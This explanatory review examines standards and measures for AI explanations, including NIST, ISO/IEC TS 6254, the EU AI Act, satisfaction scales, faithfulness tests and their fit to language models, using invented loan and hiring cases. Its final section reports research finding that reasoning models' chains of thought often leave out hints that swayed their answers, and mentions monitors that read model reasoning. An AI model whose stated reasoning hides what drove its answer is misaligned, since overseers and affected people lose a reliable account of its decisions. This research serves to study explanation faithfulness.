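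NIST does not seem to have issued a test for the four principles since. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 includes an outcome, Measure 2.9, under which an organisation explains, validates and documents its model and interprets the output in context. The framework's playbook suggests trying explanations out on users and affected people before deployment, to find out whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. A 2024 companion document on generative AI adds techniques such as gradient-based attributions and counterfactual prompts. These documents describe activities for developers to carry out but include no measure with a threshold, so two teams could follow them and reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

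### How ISO/IEC TS 6254 is organised

The ISO/IEC technical specification of September 2025 has the broadest scope. The contents list of the March 2025 ISO/IEC draft has four main parts and an annex on problems.

It begins with stakeholders and their objectives, with separate entries for users, developers, product and platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, "AI subjects" (such as our applicant) and authorities. A developer may want explanations to find bugs, while a service provider may need them to demonstrate compliance.

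The specification then covers the stages of a system's life, from inception through design, validation, deployment and monitoring to retirement. For several stages, it separates work on the explanation component from how explainability helps with that stage. During validation, for instance, the bank would evaluate its SHAP values and also use them to look for faults in the model. Teams easily confuse these two tasks, and a team that uses the values without evaluating them doesn't know whether it can trust what it finds.

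The taxonomy then sorts methods by four sets of properties:

| Set | Properties it covers |
|---|---|
| Explanation needs | The audience's expertise, scope, completeness, depth, reasoning path |
| Form | Numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based, interactive |
| Technical approach | Empirical analysis, post-hoc interpretation, inherently interpretable components, designs that build explanation into the architecture or task |
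| Technical constraints | How many kinds of model it suits, how much access it needs, how it must be displayed |

The draft resembles Sokol and Flach's fact sheets and separates the recipient's needs from the facts about the method, as Vermeire and colleagues had recommended. Its longest part is a catalogue of methods, at about 26 pages. The objectives of AI subjects share one page with nine other headings.

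Annex C lists what can go wrong. Some of its headings concern the reader's biases: confirmation bias, misinterpretation, "over-interpretation" and "abhor a vacuum". Our applicant would over-interpret a SHAP value if she took "open loans: −0.15" to mean that closing her loans would add exactly 0.15 to her score. Other headings cover excessive persuasion and how it interacts with the audience's expertise. An explanation can be so convincing that people stop checking the decision. Most checklists omit this problem because they treat a more convincing explanation as a better one. The remaining headings cover security, privacy, and presentation, including information overload.

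The ISO/IEC specification distinguishes a rationale (what affected the decision) from a justification (what would suffice for it), and this distinction shows how it differs from the other documents. Suppose the bank's policy lets it refuse anyone with more than two open loans, and our applicant has three, but the model marked her down mainly for her postcode. The loans justify the refusal, but the rationale is her postcode. A letter that mentioned only the loans would satisfy the ISO/IEC definition of an explanation, but it would fail NIST's principle of explanation accuracy and hardly be "truthful" in the ICO's sense.

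The draft defines one quality that a developer could measure. "Behavioural accuracy" is how well the outcomes implied by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. If a colleague used the bank's explanation to predict 200 decisions and got 170 right, the figure would be 0.85. The definition sets no minimum acceptable score. The specification describes methods and gives guidance on when they apply, but it contains no requirements that a bank could fail to meet.

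### The EU's AI Act and its assessment list

If our bank lends to people in the EU, the AI Act classifies its model as high-risk because Annex III includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. Two of the Act's articles, which protect different groups of people, are then relevant.

Article 13 sets out the duties of a system's provider to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider must make the system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight, and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A software company that sold our bank a scoring model would have to write these instructions for the bank, but it would have no duty to the applicant under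 this article.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a loan applicant the right to an explanation from the bank. It applies when a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Unlike the British safeguards, it applies even if the decision isn't fully automated, so the bank can't avoid it by having a loan officer sign each refusal.

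The two articles may not fit together. A vendor could argue that its model has no special ability to explain its outputs, so "where applicable" excuses it from describing one, but the bank would still have to give the applicant an explanation. Article 86 also refers to the main elements of "the decision taken", meaning the bank's decision rather than the model's score. It is unclear whether the bank must give a rationale or only a justification.

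These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 13 clearly moves to the later dates. It is less clear whether Article 86 does, because it is in a different chapter of the Act. The European Commission's original proposal for the delay listed only sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Under that wording, the right to an explanation in Article 86 would have started in August 2026, before the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

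Late standards were the main reason for the postponement. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications, with an original deadline of April 2025. Their draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, relates most directly to Article 13. Once the EU lists a finished standard, providers that follow it can presume they meet the matching legal requirement. Until then, each provider has to decide what "sufficiently transparent" means.

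The Commission's expert group had published a simpler tool in July 2020, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). One of its two questions on explainability is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The other is whether developers "continuously survey the users" to find out if they "understand the decision(s) of the AI system". The survey question is useful because it prompts developers to gather evidence from the recipients, which few official documents do. But it doesn't specify what to ask them or how many need to understand. And if "users" means the loan officers, the bank could answer yes to both questions without contacting any applicants.

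### How would a developer know?

Suppose the developer of our bank's letter has to report whether it meets each of these requirements. She could check some parts in an afternoon, but she could not determine whether the letter meets others.

| Document | What she can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| ICO and Turing guidance, 2020 | Whether the letter covers the chosen types and names a contact | Whether the explanation is meaningful |
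| ICO draft on automated decisions, 2026 | Whether the letter lists factors, data sources and a way to challenge; whether replies meet the deadline | Whether the letter helps people understand; whether human involvement is "meaningful" |
| NIST's principles | Whether there is any explanation | How accurate, how understandable, how confident |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Which methods exist and what properties they have | Everything else, since it sets no pass mark |
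| AI Act, Article 13 | Whether the instructions contain the listed items | What is "sufficiently transparent" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Whether the letter describes the system's role | What is "clear and meaningful", and which elements are "main" |
| ALTAI | Whether an explanation and a survey exist | Whether either is any good |

The British draft is the most precise about an individual decision, and Article 13 is the most precise about documentation. In both, the precise parts concern whether information is present or a deadline is met. IEEE 7001 is objective in the same way, because it checks whether features are present. Every row of the table leaves open whether the explanation is faithful to the model and whether the recipient understands it, which are the questions that matter most to our applicant.

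American credit law goes much further. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough, and the official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A developer can quickly check a refusal letter against these points. For lenders that use scoring systems, the commentary also suggests ways to pick the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Another is to compare the applicant with those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

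Suppose our bank uses a scorecard with a pass mark of 50 points:

| | Open loans | Income | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our applicant | 10 | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 22 | 11 | 58 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 16 | 26 | 8 | 50 |

Compared with all applicants, she scores 15 points lower on loans and 7 lower on income, so her loans are the main reason. Compared with those who just passed, she scores 6 points lower on loans and 11 lower on income, so her income is the main reason. The commentary accepts both methods, so even a rule this specific doesn't settle which explanation is right. The bank could name both factors here, but with forty inputs and room for four reasons, some applicants would get different reasons depending on which method it chose.

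Broad wording lets one set of guidance cover many kinds of decisions. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute wrote for every sector, and their research suggested that what people find useful in an explanation depends on the decision, the person, the data and the setting. They offer a "broad steer" because no single format would suit both a refused loan and a cancer diagnosis. A rule that named SHAP would also keep banks using it after a better method appeared. A broad requirement to be clear also lets a regulator object to a letter that gives four specific reasons, as a precise rule might require, but gives them in statistical jargon.

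Broad wording causes problems for both firms and applicants, though. Developers can't design for requirements that are unclear. Advertising and technology firms told the ICO, during its work on *AdTech 3.0*, that clearer expectations about how to meet existing requirements would help them adopt AI responsibly. Firms may also fail to notice that a rule applies to them. Arnold & Porter describe ICO research on recruitment which found that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions, several of them without realising or admitting it. Applicants will struggle to show that an explanation broke the rules if nobody knows what the rules require, and two banks can give the same person very different explanations while both sincerely claim to comply.

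The drawbacks of broad wording seem greater for the two qualities that every row of the table leaves open. A regulator could keep "meaningful" in the law and still require each organisation to state in advance how it will test its explanations and what result it will accept, and then to report the result it got. Our bank might commit to showing the letter to fifty refused applicants and checking that at least forty can name the factor that counted most against them. Each organisation would choose its own test, so the rule would suit any sector, but an auditor could still check the bank's result and an applicant could argue that forty was too low. Researchers have run a few experiments on whether more specific wording improves what developers produce.

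## How are the criteria measured, and what do the measures miss?

A bank can test a letter explaining why it refused a loan in three ways. It can send the letter to refused applicants and see what they do with it, show it to volunteers who have never applied for a loan, or calculate a score without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations into these three levels in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, and many later papers use their names for the levels.

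| Level | Who takes part | What they do | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The people the system is meant for | The real task, or part of it | Refused applicants read the letter, and the bank records whether they spot errors in their files or reapply successfully |
| Human-grounded | Members of the public | A simplified task | Volunteers read the letter and predict how the model would treat another applicant |
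| Functionally grounded | Nobody | None; software calculates a stand-in | Software counts the reasons in the letter |

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence but cost the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that humans wrote for the same task. Human-grounded tests are cheaper, and can measure different things depending on the task. If volunteers choose the better of two explanations, the test shows which one they prefer. In forward simulation, volunteers use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output, even if they think the model is wrong, so the test shows whether they understood the model.

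Functionally grounded tests make sense once somebody has shown that the stand-in works. Counting the reasons in a letter is a fair test only if people do better with fewer reasons. In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the choice of stand-ins as an open problem. They suggested building a large table of how well each explanation method performs on each real task, then searching it for patterns. They admitted that this would be expensive, since every cell needs its own experiment.

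### Faithfulness and completeness in numbers

Suppose the bank explains refusals with a small decision tree that imitates its model for people like our applicant. To measure the tree's faithfulness, the bank makes up 1,000 applications similar to hers and runs both the tree and the model on them. The tree and the model reach the same decision on 920.

faithfulness = 920 / 1,000 = 0.92

*Unifying VXAI*, a review of automatic tests (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), counts 34 sources for what it calls "output faithfulness", a common kind of measure.

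The figure of 0.92 is less impressive if the model refuses 900 of the 1,000 applications. A tree that refused every application would match the model 900 times and score 0.90 without explaining anything. The result also depends on which applications the bank considers similar. The tree can also match the model for the wrong reason. If people with many loans usually have high monthly repayments, a tree that uses only repayments will nearly always match a model that uses only the number of loans.

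The rule about open loans and income has a completeness of 0.12 on Sokol and Flach's measure because it covers 120 of the bank's 1,000 applicants. Suppose the model refused 114 of those 120, so the rule is right 95% of the time. If the bank drops the income condition, the rule covers 300 applicants, of whom the model refused 210. Completeness rises to 0.30, but accuracy falls to 70%. A bank that compared the two rules by completeness alone would choose the less accurate one.

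### One word, several tests

Moshkovitz and colleagues define "completeness" differently. They consider an explanation complete if it covers enough of the model's behaviour, evidence or logic for its intended use. Their example of an incomplete explanation is a heatmap that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist had already found, but doesn't help with the diagnosis or the next step. They also mention a stricter mathematical definition for feature attributions, which requires the contributions to add up to the output.

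In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want enough detail about the model's variables and values for people to understand what the model is doing, which rules out "vague importance metrics". Dembinsky and colleagues treat completeness as part of faithfulness. They have a separate criterion, coverage, which a method meets if it can produce an explanation for every case.

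The table applies these definitions to our applicant's SHAP values.

| What counts as complete | Result for her SHAP values |
|---|---|
| Applies to many applicants (Sokol and Flach) | Fails: it applies to 1 in 1,000 |
| Contributions add up to the output | Passes: 0.58 − 0.15 − 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.40 |
| The method can explain every case (the "coverage" of Dembinsky and colleagues) | Passes: software can calculate SHAP values for any applicant |
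| Covers enough for the intended use (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | Passes if she wants to know what counted most, fails if she wants to know what to change |
| Gives enough detail about variables and values (Afroogh and colleagues) | Fails: it doesn't show how the model combines them |

A software company could sell these values as complete and an auditor could reject them as incomplete, and both could be honest. A contract or guideline that requires completeness therefore needs to include the formula for it or state what the values will be used for.

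### Three ways to test a feature attribution

SHAP values don't predict anything, so the bank can't count how often they agree with its model. Researchers instead change the model or its inputs and see what happens. Moshkovitz and colleagues name three such tests.

- Randomising the model: the bank replaces what the model has learned with random numbers and recalculates the explanation. If open loans still come out on top, the explanation can't depend on what the model learned.
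- Perturbing the inputs: the bank changes the features that the explanation ranks highest and records how far the score moves. Giving our applicant a typical number of loans should raise her score more than giving her a typical income.
- Retraining: the bank deletes the top features from its training data, trains a new model and measures how much worse it predicts.

Randomisation catches only gross failures, because an explanation can change when the model does and still rank the features wrongly. Perturbation can produce applicants who could not exist, such as someone with no open loans who repays £600 a month on them. The model's training data included no such applicants, so its score may be odd for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Retraining avoids this problem, but the bank then tests a different model from the one being explained.

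The tests can therefore disagree. Suppose the bank's data contain the number of open loans and the monthly repayments, which are almost duplicates. If the model uses the number of loans and ignores the repayments, SHAP correctly ranks open loans first.

| Test | What happens | Verdict on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the model | The ranking changes completely | Pass |
| Give her a typical number of loans | Her score rises from 0.40 to 0.54 | Pass |
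| Retrain without the number of loans | The new model uses repayments instead, and its accuracy slips from 84% to 83% | Fail |

The explanation fails the retraining test because the bank doesn't need the number of loans, even though its present model relies on it. Duplicate features can also make the perturbation test misleading. If the model had used both features, changing only one might barely have affected the score. Perturbation seems better for our applicant, who wants to know about the model that rejected her, while retraining suits a bank deciding which data to collect.

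The most common approach in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, with 119 sources, compares explanations with a known right answer. Sometimes researchers build the data so that they know what the model must use. Often, though, the right answer is what people marked as the things they would have looked at themselves, so the test measures plausibility. A person who sees an implausible explanation can't tell whether the explanation method or the model is faulty. If the bank's software named our applicant's postcode as the main factor, the bank would have to find out whether the method or the model was at fault before blaming the software.

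### Asking the recipients

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the goodness of an explanation from people's satisfaction with it. Researchers who did not build the system judge goodness with a checklist of qualities such as clarity and precision. Users judge satisfaction, meaning how well they feel they understand the system after working with it. The two forms share many items, and *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) describes the satisfaction scale as the user's version of the checklist.

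The draft satisfaction scale had nine statements, such as that the explanation has sufficient detail or is useful to the person's goals. At a meeting of explainable-AI researchers, 35 people rated how necessary each statement was. Many were confused by "contains irrelevant details", the only statement a satisfied user would disagree with, so Hoffman and colleagues removed it. The remaining eight statements don't directly check for padding, which Grice's maxim of quantity rules out.

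Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones by having eight students and junior researchers rate explanations of cruise control, hurricane prediction and phone navigation. The bad versions were sparse, with irrelevant details and some false statements. The good ones scored higher, but the difference was only marginally significant. The researchers concluded that the scale was valid, but a test with eight people and deliberately bad explanations is weak evidence for that. Others have adopted the scale. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a version in which people choose one of five levels of agreement with statements such as "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works." Someone who misunderstands the system can still agree completely with such a statement, because the scale measures how well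 people think they understand.

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) offers a similar tool, the System Causability Scale, modelled on a quick 1986 usability questionnaire. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the total divided by 50. In the published illustration, a doctor rated a tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease. The last column adds invented ratings of the bank's letter by our applicant.

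| Statement (shortened) | Doctor | Our applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The data included all relevant known causal factors | 3 | 3 |
| I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 | 5 |
| I could change the level of detail | 5 | 1 |
| I did not need support to understand them | 5 | 5 |
| They helped me to understand causality | 5 | 5 |
| I could use them with my own knowledge | 3 | 4 |
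| I found no inconsistencies between them | 5 | 4 |
| Most people would learn to understand them quickly | 3 | 5 |
| I did not need more references | 4 | 4 |
| They were timely and efficient | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 43 | 40 |
| Score | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The lowest possible score is 0.20, and a person who answers "neutral" ten times gets 0.60, so a score of 0.80 is less high than it looks. The older usability questionnaire starts from zero and has a well-researched average of 68 out of 100 for comparison. Holzinger and colleagues also warn that the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not equal the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", which makes adding up the ratings questionable.

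A bigger problem for our bank is that a false letter could earn the same 0.80. If the letter gave our applicant's loans as the reason when the model had marked her down mainly for her income, she couldn't tell. The statement about causal factors comes closest to checking this, but she can't judge it because she has never seen the model's data.

Later researchers have also had doubts about the scale. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* notes that the scale was validated in only one small medical pilot, and *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) says that the scale's designers put brevity before "absolute validity". When *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) adapted the scale into Italian, expert raters gave the statement about most people such low scores that the translators dropped it.

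### Do satisfied people understand more?

Researchers have tested this with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing new. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Participants did ten practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds without help. During practice, one group saw only the right answers. A second group also got placebic explanations, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". A third got real explanations instead, such as that this person will live a long time and should therefore file later to raise the monthly payment.

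| Group | Average error in the test | Satisfaction with the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 years | Not asked |
| Placebic | 3.05 years | About the same as the "real" group |
| Real | 2.52 years | About the same as the "placebic" group |

The group given real explanations did significantly better than the group given placebic ones. Its lead over the group given no explanations was statistically significant for bonus payments for accuracy, but not for error. Satisfaction with the agent was statistically equivalent in the real and placebic groups. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that measuring satisfaction can't replace testing understanding.

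For their other two ratings, satisfaction with the practice and how much the explanations seemed to help, the researchers could show neither a difference nor an equivalence between real and placebic explanations. People who made fewer errors tended to give higher ratings on both (correlations with error of −0.39 and −0.32), while satisfaction with the agent was unrelated to error. Asking people whether an explanation helped may therefore be more informative than asking whether they were satisfied with the agent. However, the experiment tested whether people learned about pensions, which is not quite the same as understanding an AI system. Similarly, in the same group's earlier experiment with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), real explanations led to higher puzzle scores than placebic ones but not to significantly higher satisfaction.

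*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) comes closer to the loan case, because participants had to predict an AI's decisions. The study varied how much of the explanation was correct. With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still did, although they predicted its decisions much less accurately. Participants' five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with prediction accuracy (at most 0.24). A questionnaire can therefore look reliable because people answer its items similarly, yet still be a poor measure of what they know.

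In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large a model's error was. They all saw the model's inputs and SHAP values. Some also got a written explanation of the case, and others got one written for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% without text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with the wrong text, and these differences were well within chance. Participants were slightly more confident with either text, though the increase with the wrong text just missed statistical significance.

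Placebic explanations don't always work. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless heatmaps affected people's confidence differently from meaningful ones. In their own experiment, the placebic group was no more satisfied with the practice than the group without explanations. Shymanski and colleagues also cite a study by Chromik and colleagues, in which participants rated their own understanding lower after taking a test on it. Our bank could easily apply that result by asking applicants to name the factor that counted most against them before asking how clear the letter was. Low ratings would still be useful, because a letter that most readers find confusing needs rewriting even if it is faithful.

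### What machine-learning papers measure

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims.

| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
| Tests faithfulness | 56% |
| Proposes a new measure | 17% |
| Gives a formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
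| Includes a user study | 11% |

These figures show what the papers claim, not how good the tests were. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and disagreed with three. That 12% error rate matters little for the first row but a lot for the last two, where the shares are about as large. The survey also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. In a smaller check of two conferences on computer vision and language, about a fifth of the papers claimed a user study, but formal definitions were even rarer (0% and 4%).

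Even so, the gap between 56% and 11% is too wide to be an artefact. Most of the field's evidence is functionally grounded, meaning it relies on proxies, and few papers define what those proxies are meant to measure. Practitioners notice the result, and 44% of those in a separate survey by the same team didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

### Proposals for better measurement

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a five-point checklist for papers. It covers a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a faithfulness test that matches the goal, a concrete application, and evaluation with people in the intended setting. They warn against vague claims such as "helps trust" and against presenting a picture as proof. The test suggested for our bank's letter requires forty of fifty refused applicants to name the main factor against them. It meets the second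 point because fewer than forty might do so. A claim that the letter "makes our decisions transparent" fails that point because nothing could refute it. The checklist has no pass marks, and Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five points.

They also argue that explanation research has no signal of progress comparable to the improving predictions that deep-learning researchers could watch. This is their reply to the objection that explanation methods might advance without a theory, as deep learning did for years.

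Their proposed signal is "task-grounded objective evaluation", in which researchers rely on an automatic measure only after showing that it predicts how well people do a particular task. Suppose our bank writes letters with two, four and six reasons, and finds that 80%, 65% and 50% of readers, respectively, can pick out the change that would get them accepted. The bank can then justify using the number of reasons as a quick check on later letters. This result wouldn't justify using the same check on explanations for loan officers looking for errors in the model, who may need all six reasons. The check might even stop working for applicants, because staff who have to keep the number down could start leaving out the reasons that matter. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that such measures can supplement tests with people but not fully replace them.

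Dembinsky and colleagues built the VXAI framework to help people choose among existing measures. They found 362 sources that introduced or modified an automatic measure, and merged these measures into 41 groups. A user can look them up by the type of explanation, by how far the test interferes with the model or data, and by seven qualities: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity (faithfulness), continuity, consistency and efficiency. Our bank would look under feature attributions and faithfulness, and rule out tests that require retraining the model if it didn't have time for them.

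Unlike Sokol and Flach, Dembinsky and colleagues do not expect explanations of the same case to be comparable across models. They also point out that some evaluations are circular. Software that searches for the counterfactual with the fewest changes will do well on a measure that counts changes.

They did not compare the measures experimentally, and they report that few have a threshold for a good explanation. They recommend using several measures and including a naive or random explanation for comparison. The bank could then learn something useful without a threshold, such as that its SHAP values barely beat randomly shuffled ones on a perturbation test.

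In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose a card for documenting measures, similar to the fact sheets for methods. It has twelve fields, including the quality the measure is meant to capture, its assumptions, its known failures and its "gaming risk", meaning how an explanation could score well without being better. They completed a card for deletion, a perturbation test in which software masks the top-ranked parts of an input one after another and tracks the model's confidence. On it, they warn that an explanation can score well because removing its top-ranked parts makes the input look unnatural, and that a good explanation can score badly when the model relies on a related feature instead.

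The sample card also shows that the template lacks a field for whether high or low scores are better. The card's measure is the area under the confidence curve, so a good explanation, which makes confidence drop fast, should score low. Yet the card describes a gamed explanation as scoring "high" and a good explanation with a misleading result as scoring "artificially low". A reader who relied on this wording could rank methods backwards. Gipiškis and Kurasova hope that workshops and then larger conferences will ask for cards alongside their existing checklists, and they suggest letting language models draft the factual fields. The card doesn't settle what a good explanation is, but it would have exposed the five meanings of "completeness", since authors must give a reference for the definition they use.

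### Does an explanation have to be exact?

Some of this effort on faithfulness would be misplaced if people mainly need explanations they can use. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who held that an account of events is valuable partly because it guides action, so it must be plausible and useful as well as accurate. Li argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about some cases, and proves that a small shift in the mix of cases can be enough to expose the error.

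Li also simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four factors, trained five models that all predicted the scores well, and explained each with SHAP. In the formula, the share of available credit in use matters slightly more than missed payments, but SHAP ranked missed payments higher for two of the five models. Li concludes that one can't tell from the data which explanation is true, and proposes collecting many explanations and keeping those that help a model predict.

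This conclusion depends on what an explanation should be faithful to. Li defines faithfulness by the true relationships in the data, whereas most of the tests above compare an explanation with the model. All five SHAP results could be right about their own models, which had learned slightly different things. One model refused our applicant, and she would not learn why from a more accurate account of what makes people default.

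Moshkovitz and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be faithful to the model when a person only has to decide whether to rely on a particular output. A similar past case might help a doctor making that decision more than an exact account of the model's calculations would.

Afroogh and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same imperfection. They argue that if a second, simpler model matched the original completely, the original would not be a black box, so explanations of black boxes are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They prefer having experts verify a system's predictions to explaining them. But faithfulness comes in degrees, and a bank can partly measure it, as with the 920 matching decisions. A counterfactual doesn't need a second model, because the bank can rescore the changed application. Verifying that the bank's model predicts defaults well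 would also not answer our applicant's question.

If someone will act on an explanation, its usefulness depends on its faithfulness, because a false reason leads to wasted effort. The bank could measure usefulness directly by counting how many applicants follow the letter's advice, reapply and get the loan.

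## Do these checklists fit language models?

Most explanation checklists assume a system like the bank's credit model, which takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a score or a category. A language model takes almost any text and writes text in reply. It can therefore write its own explanations in fluent English, whether or not they have anything to do with how it reached its answer.

In another invented case, an employer has a language model compare each CV with the job description and decide whether to interview the candidate. Neil applies to manage a warehouse. He has worked in logistics for six years and supervised a team of four. The model decides against interviewing him, and the recruiter wants to know why.

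### Five kinds of explanation

| Kind | What it is | What the recruiter might see |
|---|---|---|
| Reason on request | Text the model writes after its decision, when someone asks why | "He has too little management experience" |
| Chain of thought | Text the model writes before its answer, working towards it in steps | Several paragraphs weighing his six years against his small team |
| Feature attribution | A score for each word or phrase of the input | "Team of four": −0.20; "six years": +0.15 |
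| Sparse autoencoder features | Recurring patterns in the model's internal activity, which someone has to label | "Seniority" and "male name" were active |
| Internal activity translated into text | A description of that activity by a second model | "Candidate with thin leadership record, heading for a refusal" |

A reason on request is the easiest of these to get and to read. But the model writes it after the decision, so it may not match whatever produced the "no". In ISO/IEC's terms, the recruiter may get a justification when she wanted a rationale. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, because each word a model writes depends on the words before it. Developers of "reasoning models" train them to write long chains of thought, though users may see only the answer that follows.

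Sparse autoencoders work on activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as the long lists of numbers a model computes between taking in words and producing them. A sparse autoencoder breaks each list into a few features from a large dictionary it learned. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

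A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model they are studying. The first copy describes the model's activations in words, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

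Research has moved towards models' internals faster than practice has. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed, 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders, and 18% with feature attribution. But in their separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 71% had used feature attribution. Checklists written for feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME therefore still cover much of what people use.

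### Which checklist items carry over?

| Item | Verdict | Question for the hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Feature types | Needs rewording | Does the explanation refer to word fragments, phrases, facts about Neil or learned features? |
| Scope | Needs rewording | Does it cover this answer, every answer to this prompt, or the model under any prompt? |
| Stability | Needs rewording | How often does the decision change from run to run, and how often does the explanation? |
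| Audience | Carries over | Is it for Neil, the recruiter or the developer? |
| Faithfulness | No agreed answer | Did the stated reason affect the decision, and how does anyone know? |

The fact sheets include a question about whether a method handles numbers, categories or both. Choosing the unit to score is harder with text. Language models process words in fragments called tokens, and the recruiter would learn nothing from a score for the fragment "super" in "supervised". Developers can group tokens into phrases or lines of the CV, but a different grouping may give different scores.

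Scope changes because the bank's model does one job, while Neil's model screens candidates only because the employer prompted it to. Rewording the prompt could change how much the model's decisions depend on experience. Anyone giving a global explanation therefore has to state which prompt and model version it covers.

Stability is more complicated because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same CV can get different decisions. Suppose the employer runs Neil's application 30 times and gets 21 refusals and 9 invitations. A full explanation of his refusal would have to mention chance. A method that gave the same reason every time would pass the old stability item but leave out the role of chance.

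The audience item needs only a small addition, because software now reads explanations too. Developers run monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and a text that is far too long for a reader like Neil may work well for a monitor.

Faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, is the hardest item to apply to language models. The recruiter can add up SHAP values and compare the total with the model's score, but can't do the same with the sentences in a written explanation.

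### Does written reasoning mention what drove the answer?

Researchers can plant a hint in a question, check whether it changes the model's answer, and then see whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint, such as an opinion about the right answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

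Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models from DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, OpenAI, Baidu, AI2, NVIDIA, StepFun and ByteDance. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint, 41,832 runs in all. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its influenced answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

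These rates depend on the classifier used to measure them. When Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of classifier can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 40% and 90%, but a five-point difference is too small to justify ranking one model above another.

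Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the final answers may leave out the acknowledgement simply because they are shorter. A keyword match can also show that a text mentions a hint without showing that it admits the hint's influence. Either way, a recruiter who sees only the final answer is less likely to learn what influenced it. A checklist for language models should therefore specify whether the thinking or the final answer counts as the explanation.

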